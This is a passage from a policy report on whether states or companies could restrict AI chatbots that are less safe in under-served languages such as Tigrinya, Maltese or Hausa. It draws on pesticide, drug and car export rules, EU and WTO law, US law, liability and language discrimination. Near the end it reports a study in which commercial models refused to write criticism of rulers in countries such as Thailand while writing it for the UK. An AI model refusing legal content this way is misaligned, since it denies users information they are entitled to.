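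France acted before the Commission did, and since January 2022 it has forbidden companies to produce, store or transport pesticides containing substances that the EU bans, including for export. But the ban covered only finished products, so companies could still ship the pure active substances abroad for someone else to mix, and French authorities approved thousands of tonnes of exports in 2022. A national ban also doesn't stop a company from supplying the same customers from a factory in another EU country. Belgium's ban took effect in 2025, too late to change the 2024 figures.

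The French experience is stronger evidence that the ban was poorly drafted than that export bans are futile. Lawmakers could easily make the same mistake with AI. If a law stopped a developer from offering its chatbot in a country but not from selling access to the underlying model, a local firm could build its own chatbot on that model.

### Drugs and pesticides from the United States

American law long treated drug exports more strictly than pesticide exports. *A Policy Aground* (Brownstein, 1980) describes rules under which a manufacturer could export a pesticide it had never registered in the United States if it told the importing country that the product was unregistered, but couldn't export an unapproved drug at all. In 1976, 30% of American pesticide exports, or about 73,000 tonnes, were products that nobody could legally use in the United States.

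Two scandals drew attention to the trade. From 1971 to 1976 an American company sold leptophos, a pesticide that damages the nervous system, to countries including Colombia, Egypt and Indonesia, though it had never registered the product at home. In Egypt people blamed it for the deaths of several farmers and more than 1,200 water buffalo. The other scandal involved children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant that causes cancer. The United States banned such clothing in 1977, but companies kept exporting it for over a year, shipping about 2.4 million garments, according to Multinational Monitor (1992), a magazine that campaigned against the trade.

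#### Carter's 33-day order

President Jimmy Carter's administration began work on a policy for exporting hazardous goods in 1978 and took more than two years over it. The legal basis was a 1979 export law that, according to the U.S. Code (2014), called for special attention to hazardous goods the United States had banned or severely restricted, if exporting them could harm the country's reputation. But Carter also wanted more exports, and in February 1980 his *United States Export Policy Statement on Reduction of Export Disincentives* (1980) urged Americans not to relax "the export drive".

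Carter signed the order on 15 January 1981, five days before he left office. It covered drugs, pesticides, industrial chemicals, medical devices and consumer goods. The State Department would tell importing governments about every American regulatory action on a product they wanted to buy, and about the product's proven hazards. "Extremely hazardous" products would need an export licence, which the Commerce Department would grant only if the importing country knew the facts and had no objection.

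Reagan's one-sentence *Executive Order 12290* (1981) revoked it 33 days later, on 17 February, on the grounds that the 1979 law should impose "the minimum regulatory burden".

Companies had made a fuller case against the policy while Carter's officials were drafting it. Du Pont, a chemical manufacturer, said it would discourage exports when the country's trade balance was already poor. It also warned that American companies might have to produce abroad to meet foreign competition. In 1982 two members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet, Malcolm Baldrige and Alexander Haig, added several objections to notices. Scherr (1982), in *Reagan to U.S. Exporters*, summarised their report:

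- Companies found the notices costly and often ineffective.
- Many developing countries lacked the scientific staff to make use of them.
- The notice went to the first country a product reached, which might sell it on to another.

Baldrige and Haig argued that forbidding the export of a drug only led the importing country to buy it elsewhere, and they wanted to allow exports of unapproved drugs. For most other products, they wanted to replace notices about particular shipments with an annual list and an announcement whenever American rules changed.

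Some critics thought Carter's officials had asked for too little. Angela Blackwell, a lawyer for a group of civil rights and health organisations, pointed out that the government was proposing to protect foreigners with warnings, when it had banned these products at home because warnings weren't enough to protect Americans. The steelworkers' union wanted strict export controls on every banned or significantly restricted substance, and a warning to foreign countries when a company moved a dangerous factory there.

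Scherr, a lawyer at an American environmental group, thought better notices would be enough in most cases. He gave examples of notices that had worked. South Korea rejected a shipment of contaminated animal fat, Canada stopped an import of children's lamps with lead paint, and Greece ended the use of a pesticide that American regulators had never approved. Scherr chose these examples as an advocate, and all three governments were able to act on the notices, so the examples do little to answer the objection about countries with fewer experts. Scherr replied to that objection that the American government had the experts, so it should do more of the work.

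His argument applies even more strongly to AI, since most states can't assess a leading model. A notice saying that a developer has no safety results for Amharic would at least be easy to understand.

#### The rules since then

Exporters of unregistered pesticides still only have to give notice. They must get the foreign buyer to sign a statement acknowledging that the product isn't registered in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency sends the statement to the importing government, but the exporter doesn't have to wait for that government's reply.

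Congress relaxed the drug rule twice. In 1986 it allowed companies to export drugs not yet approved at home to 21 countries whose regulators were able to review them. Since 1996 companies have been able to export such a drug to any country where it is legal, if it has been approved by one of a group of trusted authorities that includes those of the EU, Japan, Canada and South Africa. The rule relies on another capable regulator's judgment in place of the exporting country's. India now similarly relies on other regulators' judgment when it considers waiving local drug trials.

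A company with factories abroad could easily avoid the older prohibition. Upjohn made Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive, through a Belgian subsidiary and exported it to more than 80 countries while American regulators refused to approve it because it had caused cancer in test animals. Upjohn was evading the law, as Multinational Monitor said, but the same regulators approved the drug as a contraceptive in October 1992, and many countries still use it widely.

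A stricter export rule would have denied those countries a drug that the United States later accepted. Even if the American refusal had been right for American women, it could have been wrong for women in places where pregnancy is more dangerous and other contraceptives are scarce, because they have more to gain from the drug. Similarly, a chatbot that is too unreliable for a Boston hospital might still help where there is no doctor.

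### Cars that are less safe in poorer countries

Car makers have sold weaker versions of their cars in poorer countries for decades, mostly legally. In early 2014, Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes public crash tests, showed how large the difference could be. It published the results of 64 km/h crash tests on the cheapest versions of five small cars popular in India. None had airbags, and all five scored zero stars out of five for protecting adults.

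One of these cars was the Volkswagen Polo. The European version came with several airbags as standard and had earned five stars from a sister organisation in 2009. The two organisations' stars aren't equivalent, so the gap between the versions isn't exactly five stars. Global NCAP later compared cars more directly by crashing them into each other.

| Year | Cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Indian Volkswagen Polo, without airbags and then with two | Zero stars without airbags, four with them |
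| 2016 | Nissan Tsuru, sold new in Mexico, against a Nissan Versa sold in the United States | The Tsuru's cabin collapsed, and its driver would probably have died |
| 2020 | New Nissan Hardbody pickup from South Africa against a used Nissan Navara from Europe | The Hardbody's driver would probably have died, while the Navara's would probably have walked away |

The Tsuru was an old design, so that crash compared two generations of car as well as two markets. But the last result was useful to South African buyers, because a used European pickup gave much better protection than a new local one.

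Manufacturers replied that their cars met local law and that Global NCAP tested at a higher speed than the law required. The usual legal test for a frontal crash is at 56 km/h, while Global NCAP's is at 64 km/h. Because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, the faster test involves about 31% more energy, so a car could pass the legal test and fail Global NCAP's. In 2014, however, India didn't yet require even the 56 km/h test.

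Some companies changed their cars quickly. Volkswagen made two airbags standard on the Indian Polo. The day before the 2016 crash test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru. In 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first Indian-made car to score five stars, and Tata advertised the rating.

The ratings' effect on the whole market is harder to judge, because the law was changing too. India began requiring crash tests for new models in 2017 and a driver's airbag in every new car in 2019, and started its own star ratings in 2023. Mexico was also about to tighten its rules when Nissan dropped the Tsuru. And the risk of a bad score didn't always deter companies. Maruti Suzuki, India's largest car maker, launched the S-Presso in 2019, and it scored zero stars the next year.

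The quickest improvements came where the fault was simple. The Polo's body held its shape in the crash, so adding airbags was enough to raise its score. Airbags alone would have helped three of the other cars much less, because their bodies gave way. AI systems may differ in the same way. If a model understands Hausa but answers harmful requests, its developer can add a Hausa filter, but a filter won't fix a model that can't translate into Tigrinya.

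An export ban would have applied to only one of these cars, the used Navara, which was the safe one. Volkswagen built the Indian Polo in India, and Nissan built the Tsuru in Mexico and the Hardbody in South Africa. A ban on selling cars without airbags could also have caused deaths if it had kept poorer families on motorcycles. Tata Motors promoted its very cheap Nano as safer than a scooter carrying a whole family, which may have been true even though the Nano was one of the five cars that scored zero.

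### The proposal to stop exports of banned AI

The European Parliament tried to write an export ban into the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, later published as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), would have extended the law to EU-based companies that offered systems for these banned practices outside the EU. Parliament argued that practices which violate fundamental rights in Europe are equally unacceptable elsewhere.

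National governments had to agree, but their December 2022 position contained no export clause. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the competing versions side by side. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023. The following March, the European Parliament (2024) adopted a text that replaced its earlier amendments and did not include the export clause.

Negotiators worked in private, and no official explanation for the omission is known. Governments may have thought that existing controls were enough. Since 2021, EU law has let national authorities require a licence for exporting surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression. But that law covers only some of what the AI Act forbids, and authorities decide case by case.

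An export ban may also have been hard to draft because the Act mostly forbids uses, not products. For example, an employer in the EU may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same software can be legal in a Paris clinic and illegal in a Paris office. A ban would have to cover either all such software, including software sold for legitimate uses, or only sales to foreign customers who plan a prohibited use, which the seller may not know about.

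Human rights groups had supported the ban. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, published during the final negotiations, Amnesty International accused EU lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" for seeming ready to allow exports of technologies they were considering banning at home. It said China had used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes targeting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These examples show that European companies have sold surveillance technology to abusive authorities, but the proposed clause might not have stopped those sales, since the Act doesn't prohibit every surveillance system.

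The AI Act doesn't stop exports of the systems it prohibits in the EU, and this gap now covers more systems. In 2026 the EU added AI for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, to the list of prohibited practices. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that the EU still hasn't dealt with exports of prohibited systems. Other laws may stop some of these sales, particularly of tools for making child abuse material.

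### When a product fails only abroad

Most of these export rules depend on a decision at home. A regulator in Brussels or Washington bans a pesticide or declines to approve a drug, and the duty to warn foreign governments follows. A language-specific safety gap may not lead to any such decision. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English and German could meet every standard that the United States or Germany sets for its own citizens, and still tell someone in Asmara that she has syphilis instead of smallpox. The Parliament's clause wouldn't have covered this chatbot, because the EU doesn't forbid medical chatbots. The American drug rule would allow its export, since several trusted regulators might have approved it without anyone testing it in Tigrinya.

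Under the Rotterdam Convention, a developing country can propose listing a pesticide product that causes severe harm under local conditions of use, even if no rich country has banned it. Burkina Faso did this for a concentrated form of the weedkiller paraquat after a survey found many poisonings among farmers. The expert committee agreed, but a few countries objected, and members had still not listed the product at their 2025 meeting.

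A similar route for AI would suit countries that can't test models. Eritrea's health ministry could submit a file of dangerous mistranslations from its clinics, and exporting states would pass it to the developer and to other countries with Tigrinya speakers. The ministry would need staff to notice and record the errors, but not a laboratory. Its file could prove that a problem exists, though not how often it occurs. The paraquat case is also a reason not to give every country a veto.

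To act before anyone is hurt, an exporting state would need a different trigger, namely a lack of adequate test results in the importing country's languages. It could then notify the importing country, wait for its consent or forbid the export. The United States showed with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that it can cut off foreign users within hours. But US regulators have no more safety tests in languages such as Tigrinya than anyone else, and whether such controls would comply with trade law is a separate question.

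A consent system would need a rule for governments that don't reply. If silence meant refusal, people could lose a chatbot they already use because their government was slow to respond. One compromise would be to follow the pesticide rules, which often let trade continue in a chemical that a country already uses. For AI, that would mean asking for consent only for new products or new uses, such as a chatbot's first medical version in Amharic.

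A country could also extend its own safety standards to cover the languages its immigrants speak. Tigrinya, for example, is spoken in Boston as well as Asmara. If American regulators required medical translation tools to pass a test in every language that hospitals use them for, a tool that failed in Tigrinya would fail the American standard, and the United States could report that finding to other countries. This would help most with languages that have many speakers in rich countries, but it wouldn't help with languages whose speakers rarely emigrate.

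## Would a restriction be lawful?

No known treaty or statute directly addresses keeping an AI system out of a country because it is less safe in the local language, so a court would have to apply general law on trade, free speech, product liability and discrimination. Whether a restriction is lawful depends on who imposes it and how much it covers.

| Who restricts | Main legal obstacle | Version that is easiest to defend |
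|---|---|---|
| Host state outside the EU | Trade promises and people's right to receive information | A published test for particular uses that local systems must pass too |
| EU member state | EU law leaves few of these decisions to national governments | Action against one high-risk system |
| US government | Free speech and the limited purposes of export law | A notice to the importing country or to users |
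| Company | Discrimination law in some countries | Switching off one function in one language, wherever the user lives |

### Trade rules for a host state

Suppose Nigeria required every chatbot that gives medical advice to pass a safety test in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Trade lawyers would probably call such a chatbot a service, because it answers over the internet, usually from servers abroad. If so, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply.

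Two rules in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) cover only the services a country has promised to open. Article XVII requires the country to treat foreign services no less favourably than similar local ones, and Article XVI forbids it to cap the number of suppliers or the amount of service. Most countries' lists of promises date from the 1990s and don't mention chatbots, so governments could argue over whether an old promise on "data processing" covers them. A government that made no relevant promise isn't bound by either rule. It must still treat all WTO members alike under Article II, with few exceptions, so Nigeria couldn't test American chatbots and exempt Chinese ones.

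WTO judges can find that a test treats companies unequally, even if every company must take it, when it shifts competition in favour of local ones. A Nigerian start-up with plenty of Hausa data might pass more easily than a large American company. A footnote to Article XVII helps Nigeria here, since a country need not compensate foreign companies for disadvantages that come from being foreign. But the footnote doesn't excuse a rule that adds to those disadvantages, for example by accepting results only from a laboratory that foreign companies can't use.

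The leading case on market access is about gambling. The United States had promised to open its market for recreational services but banned online betting, and Antigua complained. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the total ban amounted to a quota of zero, which broke Article XVI. A language test is a quality standard, so it would usually fall outside that article. But if a language has no usable test, no company can pass, and judges might treat the requirement as a quota of zero too.

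A rule that breaks a trade commitment can still be lawful under Article XIV, which allows measures necessary to protect health or public morals. Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how far the measure serves it and how much trade it restricts. The complaining country can then propose a milder measure that would protect people equally well. The United States would surely propose a warning label. Nigeria could reply that a label doesn't protect a patient whose nurse uses the tool, but Nigeria would need evidence of harm, not only poor test scores.

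The measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily or act as a disguised trade barrier. The United States lost the gambling case on this point. The judges accepted that its ban was necessary to protect public morals, but an American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A government that pursued Gemini and overlooked a local chatbot with worse faults, as India seems to have done with Krutrim in 2024, would have the same problem.

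Under Article VII, a government may accept another country's test certificates, but it must give other members a fair chance to show that theirs are as good. For example, Nigeria could accept a Hausa test from Niger, but it would also have to consider one from Ghana.

These rules are hard to enforce. Only governments can bring cases, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a country that loses can usually stall the ruling by appealing. Eritrea doesn't belong to the WTO.

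#### When the goods rules apply

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is stricter in one way, because it forbids technical requirements that restrict trade more than necessary, whatever a country has promised. The agreement excludes services, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot on a website. But it would cover physical products with AI inside, such as translating earphones, and compulsory warnings on their boxes.

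WTO members have never settled which of the two treaties governs downloaded software. As a precaution, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade in 2021. A host state could do the same with a language test, which would let other governments comment before the rule took effect.

#### Promises to the United States

Some governments have promised more to the United States than to the WTO. In trade agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed not to discriminate against American digital services. Applying the same test to everyone would be compatible with that promise, at least on paper. How long such promises will last is uncertain, because in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed many governments to negotiate.

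Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages as national languages alongside Spanish. Under its 2020 agreement with the United States and Canada, it may not treat their digital products less favourably than its own (Article 19.4) or demand source code as a condition of sale (Article 19.16). Neither article would stop Mexico from testing every chatbot in Nahuatl, because testers only need to ask questions and grade the answers. A rule requiring developers to hand over their source code for inspection would be much riskier.

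For a small country, American pressure may matter more than any of these texts. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that he thought unfair to American technology companies. A language test could provoke tariffs even if it were lawful.

### What can an EU country do on its own?

Malta is a useful example because Maltese has only about half a million speakers and little digital text. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Maltese, Malta's government would have less freedom to act than Nigeria's.

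Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a language test. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for sorting emergency patients and assessing asylum claims. The data used to develop and test such a system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflects that setting.

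Neither article mentions language. The provider of a triage system for Maltese hospitals could hardly claim that its data reflected the setting if none of the data were in Maltese. But English is also an official language of Malta, and the provider might say it intended the system only for English speakers.

These duties also don't cover some of the most worrying uses. A general chatbot isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes. The Act's preamble lists translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside the high-risk category (recital 53). An asylum office might therefore use an untested Tigrinya translation tool without triggering Article 10(4), even though a mistranslation can decide the case.

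The duties have not started either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028.

#### National action against a risky system

The procedure in the European Union's *Article 79* begins when a national authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

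1. The authority checks whether the system complies with the AI Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country.
4. The ban counts as justified if no other member state and no EU official objects within three months.

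Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can keep a system out of its country only if there is a breach of the Act. When it notifies a ban, it has to say whether the fault is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a defect in the technical standards or a breach of the transparency rules. Bad medical advice in Maltese from a general chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

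The European Union's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024) lets a national authority act against a system that obeys every rule but is still dangerous. That fits a system that passes its tests in German but is unsafe for patients who use it in Maltese. However, Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

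The 2026 amendments also moved enforcement for the largest chatbots from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. With a few exceptions, the Office now has sole power to enforce the Act against a company that makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Malta's authority can send the Office a reasoned request to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Malta keeps its powers over a local firm that builds a triage tool on someone else's model, and over a hospital that uses such a tool.

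#### Why Malta couldn't simply pass its own law

The AI Act replaces separate national rules with common ones. It prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to, as Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. Courts have not yet decided how far this applies to systems on which the Act imposes hardly any duties, such as general chatbots in most of their uses.

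An older law, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, would probably stop Malta anyway. OpenAI serves Europeans through an Irish company, and the directive lets other member states restrict an online service based in Ireland only case by case, for reasons such as public health. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria couldn't impose general duties on platforms based in Ireland. A law requiring every chatbot to pass a Maltese test would impose the same kind of general duty.

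A company that wanted to withdraw voluntarily from Malta would face the EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation. It forbids traders to refuse customers online services because of their nationality or where in the EU they live, with exceptions such as services that mainly provide copyright works. OpenAI could withhold a new subscription from the whole EU, but it would have trouble selling the subscription in Italy while refusing residents of Malta. Switching off medical advice in Maltese for everyone would be legally safer, because the limit would depend on what people type.

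### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This brings it under the strictest part of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires such a service to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks it creates in the EU. It must also do so before launching a function likely to affect those risks critically. The assessment must consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those particular to one member state (Prighter, *Article 34*).

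This is the clearest duty in EU law to consider language, and it doesn't depend on the high-risk category. Public health is among the risks the company must consider, so a pattern of dangerous answers in Maltese would be relevant. The duty isn't limited to official languages, but it only covers people in the EU, so it includes Tigrinya speakers in Stockholm but not in Asmara.

The duty doesn't apply yet, because it starts four months after OpenAI received the Commission's decision. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives "end of November", which doesn't fit the four months.

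The designation's scope is less certain. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The user numbers include only people who use that function, about 185.6 million a month in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the designation clearly covers the search function, and that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission decides that the chat function doesn't count, the designation would cover a mistranslated diagnosis only when ChatGPT had searched the web.

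OpenAI will write the assessment itself, but it must pay for an independent audit. It must reduce the risks it finds, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes. The law sets no pass mark for any language. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took two years after designating the shopping site Temu to fine it for a poor risk assessment.

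Outside researchers may find problems sooner, because they will be able to apply for OpenAI's data. But Germany's regulator had received only eight applications of this kind by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. On its own page, OpenAI asks European authorities to write to it in English and says it will use internal translation tools if they can't, which is a small sign of how the company handles languages.

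### Could the United States ban exports to protect foreign users?

If the United States barred American companies from offering untested medical chatbots in Tigrinya to people abroad, purely for those people's safety, trade law would be a smaller obstacle than it would be for a host state. The WTO's goods treaty forbids most export bans, but its services agreement has no similar general rule. American law would raise harder questions.

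The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mainly serves national security and foreign policy. Its aims include protecting human rights, so officials could argue that protecting Eritreans from dangerous medical advice qualifies, though that would stretch the law considerably. The Act also repealed almost all of the 1979 law that Carter's order on hazardous goods relied on, including its passage on goods banned in the United States. It is also disputed whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export, as the lawsuit over Anthropic's Fable 5 may show.

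The president's emergency powers are a weaker legal basis for a restriction. They require a threat to the United States that comes largely from abroad, but here an American product would endanger people in other countries. The law granting these powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also bars the president from restricting exports of "information or informational materials", which seems to cover a chatbot's answers. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an order against TikTok.

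#### Free speech

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under its constitution. So an Eritrean patient couldn't challenge the ban, though the American developer could. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that speech to foreign audiences has no protection. It struck down rules under which officials judged the content of American documentaries before certifying them for export benefits.

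Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide. If other courts do protect them as speech, restricting only answers in Tigrinya would be hard to defend. In 1989 a court in California treated the choice of language as a form of expression when it struck down a city's rule that shop signs in foreign characters must give half their space to English lettering.

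The government could reply that it was regulating a dangerous product. That argument would be more convincing for a tool that calculates doses than for a general chatbot, which people also use to discuss politics and religion.

A warning would probably be easier to defend than a ban, since American courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts. But in 2018 the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made some pregnancy centres publish a notice in as many as 13 languages, partly because the requirement was so burdensome. A chatbot can avoid that burden by showing each user one sentence in the language they are writing in.

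### Who pays for harm in one language?

Developers also have to consider claims by people their systems harm. In two American cases from the early 1990s, courts addressed whether a manufacturer must warn customers in a language they can read.

In 1986 a mother in California gave children's aspirin to her baby, Jorge Ramirez, who had a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness linked to aspirin, and suffered severe brain damage. The package carried a warning in English, but his mother read only Spanish. The manufacturer, Plough, knew Spanish speakers bought the product and had advertised it to them in Spanish. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), California's highest court nevertheless ruled for the company. Federal rules required only an English warning, and the judges thought legislators and regulators were better placed to decide which other languages to require.

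*Stanley Industries v. Barr* (1992) had the opposite outcome. Two Spanish-speaking workers in Florida used linseed oil, and a fire broke out, apparently because rags soaked in the oil had ignited by themselves. The label warned of this in English. The manufacturer and the shop had advertised in Miami's Spanish-language media, so a federal judge let a jury decide whether the label needed Spanish or at least symbols.

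*Ramirez* carries more weight, because *Stanley* was only a preliminary ruling by a trial court. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim over a gas heater sold in Miami, partly because the seller hadn't aimed its marketing at Spanish speakers. But the *Ramirez* judges left open whether a company would be liable if its foreign-language advertising misled people about the risks. A developer that advertises its chatbot as fluent in Hausa without having tested it comes close to that situation.

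The aspirin was the same for everyone, and only the warning failed to reach some customers. By contrast, a chatbot that confuses antibiotics with insecticide in Tigrinya is itself worse in that language, so the claim would be that the product is defective.

#### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Courts have been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia to identify wild mushrooms. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. If a patient sued the developer of a medical translator, the two sides would dispute whether it was more like a chart or a book.

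The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

A new EU directive may change the result for AI because it treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. To decide whether a product is defective, courts will consider the safety people are entitled to expect and the needs of the group the product is meant for. A system sold to Maltese hospitals could be defective only because it is less safe in Maltese. Companies will probably argue that the directive covers faults in software but not the content of an answer, and no court has ruled on this yet.

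#### The case against Meta in Kenya

The best-known attempt to hold a company liable for harm in under-served languages concerns Facebook in Ethiopia. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts gave his home address and threatened him. Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, are suing Meta in Nairobi with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They say Facebook's recommendation system spread violent posts during the Tigray war. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

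On 3 April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that isn't registered in Kenya, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). The court also sent the case to a panel of several judges because it raised new and complex questions, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). No later judgment on Meta's liability is known.

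Justice Lawrence Mugambi found that he had jurisdiction over Meta because of the work content moderators did in Kenya, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's High Court Affirms Jurisdiction On Meta Violations in Ethiopia*. A court might not have the same basis for jurisdiction over a developer that offers a chatbot in Amharic but employs nobody in the region. If so, a company that hires local reviewers would be easier to sue than one that doesn't. Even a claimant who wins in Nairobi may need an American or Irish court to enforce the judgment.

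### Could withholding a language be discrimination?

A company that drops support for Tigrinya to avoid liability may face a claim of language discrimination instead. Kanepajs and colleagues rely on the ban on such discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments, so it is doubtful that a user could enforce the ban against a private developer.

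US federal law doesn't explicitly ban businesses from discriminating against customers by language, so claimants have to argue that a language rule is really discrimination by national origin. California law does protect a customer's "primary language", but it doesn't require businesses to offer services in any language other than English. A company there could probably leave Tigrinya out of its product, but it probably couldn't refuse someone an account because she speaks Tigrinya.

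South African law is much tougher. Its constitution and Equality Act forbid both the government and private parties to discriminate unfairly on grounds that include language. Once a complainant shows that a company treated people differently on one of these grounds, the company has to prove that the treatment was fair. A developer that removed medical advice in isiZulu but kept it in English would need good test results to justify the difference. But it could face the same kind of claim if it knowingly offered a more dangerous service in isiZulu.

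In both cases the company's best defence is evidence. The company would have to show that the function was substantially more dangerous in isiZulu, that the restriction went no further than necessary and that it was trying to fix the fault. A company that dropped the language only because testing cost too much would have a weaker case.

American hospitals already have a more precise rule. Since 2024, federal regulations have required health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator check machine translations when accuracy is essential. The regulations also treat failing to give patients usable language help as discrimination. A hospital that followed the rule would have caught the word "insecticide" in the Boston patient's note before sending it, without anyone having to withdraw Google Translate.

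### When "unsafe" is a pretext

Governments have often cited public safety when blocking technology that embarrassed them. Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by the country's president. The government said people used Twitter to undermine Nigeria's existence. The suspension lasted seven months, and a West African regional court later ruled it unlawful. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's answers after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

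Some governments could use a language-safety rule as a pretext for restricting information, but human rights law offers a way to tell pretexts from honest rules. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to receive information across borders. A government may restrict that right only by a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as public health, and no more than necessary. Most countries have joined the treaty, but Malaysia hasn't, and China has signed without ratifying it.

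India's 2024 permission rule would probably have failed the test of legality because its terms were vague and its legal basis was unclear. A sound rule would name the languages, the pass mark and the uses it covers before anyone sees test results, and would let companies appeal to a court.

To show that a restriction is necessary, a government needs evidence that the system harms people in that language and that a milder step wouldn't be enough. One alarming screenshot is not sufficient evidence. The blocks on Grok in January 2026 had a stronger basis because the sexual images were real, numerous and easy to verify. However, blocking the entire chatbot also stopped its harmless uses.

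A restriction must also be proportionate. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites to block a single web page. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, likewise considers general bans on websites and similar systems incompatible with Article 19. Banning an entire chatbot because it handles medical questions less safely in Tigrinya would have the same flaw, which could be avoided by restricting only its medical answers in that language.

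These tests work only where judges are free to apply them. Eritrea has joined the Covenant but has no independent courts to enforce it against the government. Foreign developers and exporting states can still use the tests to decide whether to cooperate with a request.

Censorship can also happen without a block. If officials write the questions that count as unsafe, as they do in China, developers may train their models to avoid criticising the government. The Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes a study by the Meta Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The board put seven political requests to ten commercial models in English, as a user in Australia. Overall, the models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom than in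 countries that punish such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand.

The board couldn't establish why. The bias may have come from the training data, or companies may have been avoiding legal trouble. Either way, someone in Brisbane lost access to criticism that is legal in Australia, and a safety test that rewarded such refusals in Thai could make this worse. The risk is smaller if a rule covers only errors that an independent bilingual doctor can confirm, such as turning smallpox into syphilis, and the test excludes political answers.

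## What would a restriction cost companies, and would milder measures do as well?

A test graded by bilingual doctors is easier to defend in court than a vague ban. But it is expensive, and a company would have to repeat it for each language and each new version of its model. Companies could object that this cost would push them out of small markets and favour their largest competitors. They could also say that people who lose access to a mainstream system will turn to models that nobody has tested in their language.

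### What it costs to test one language

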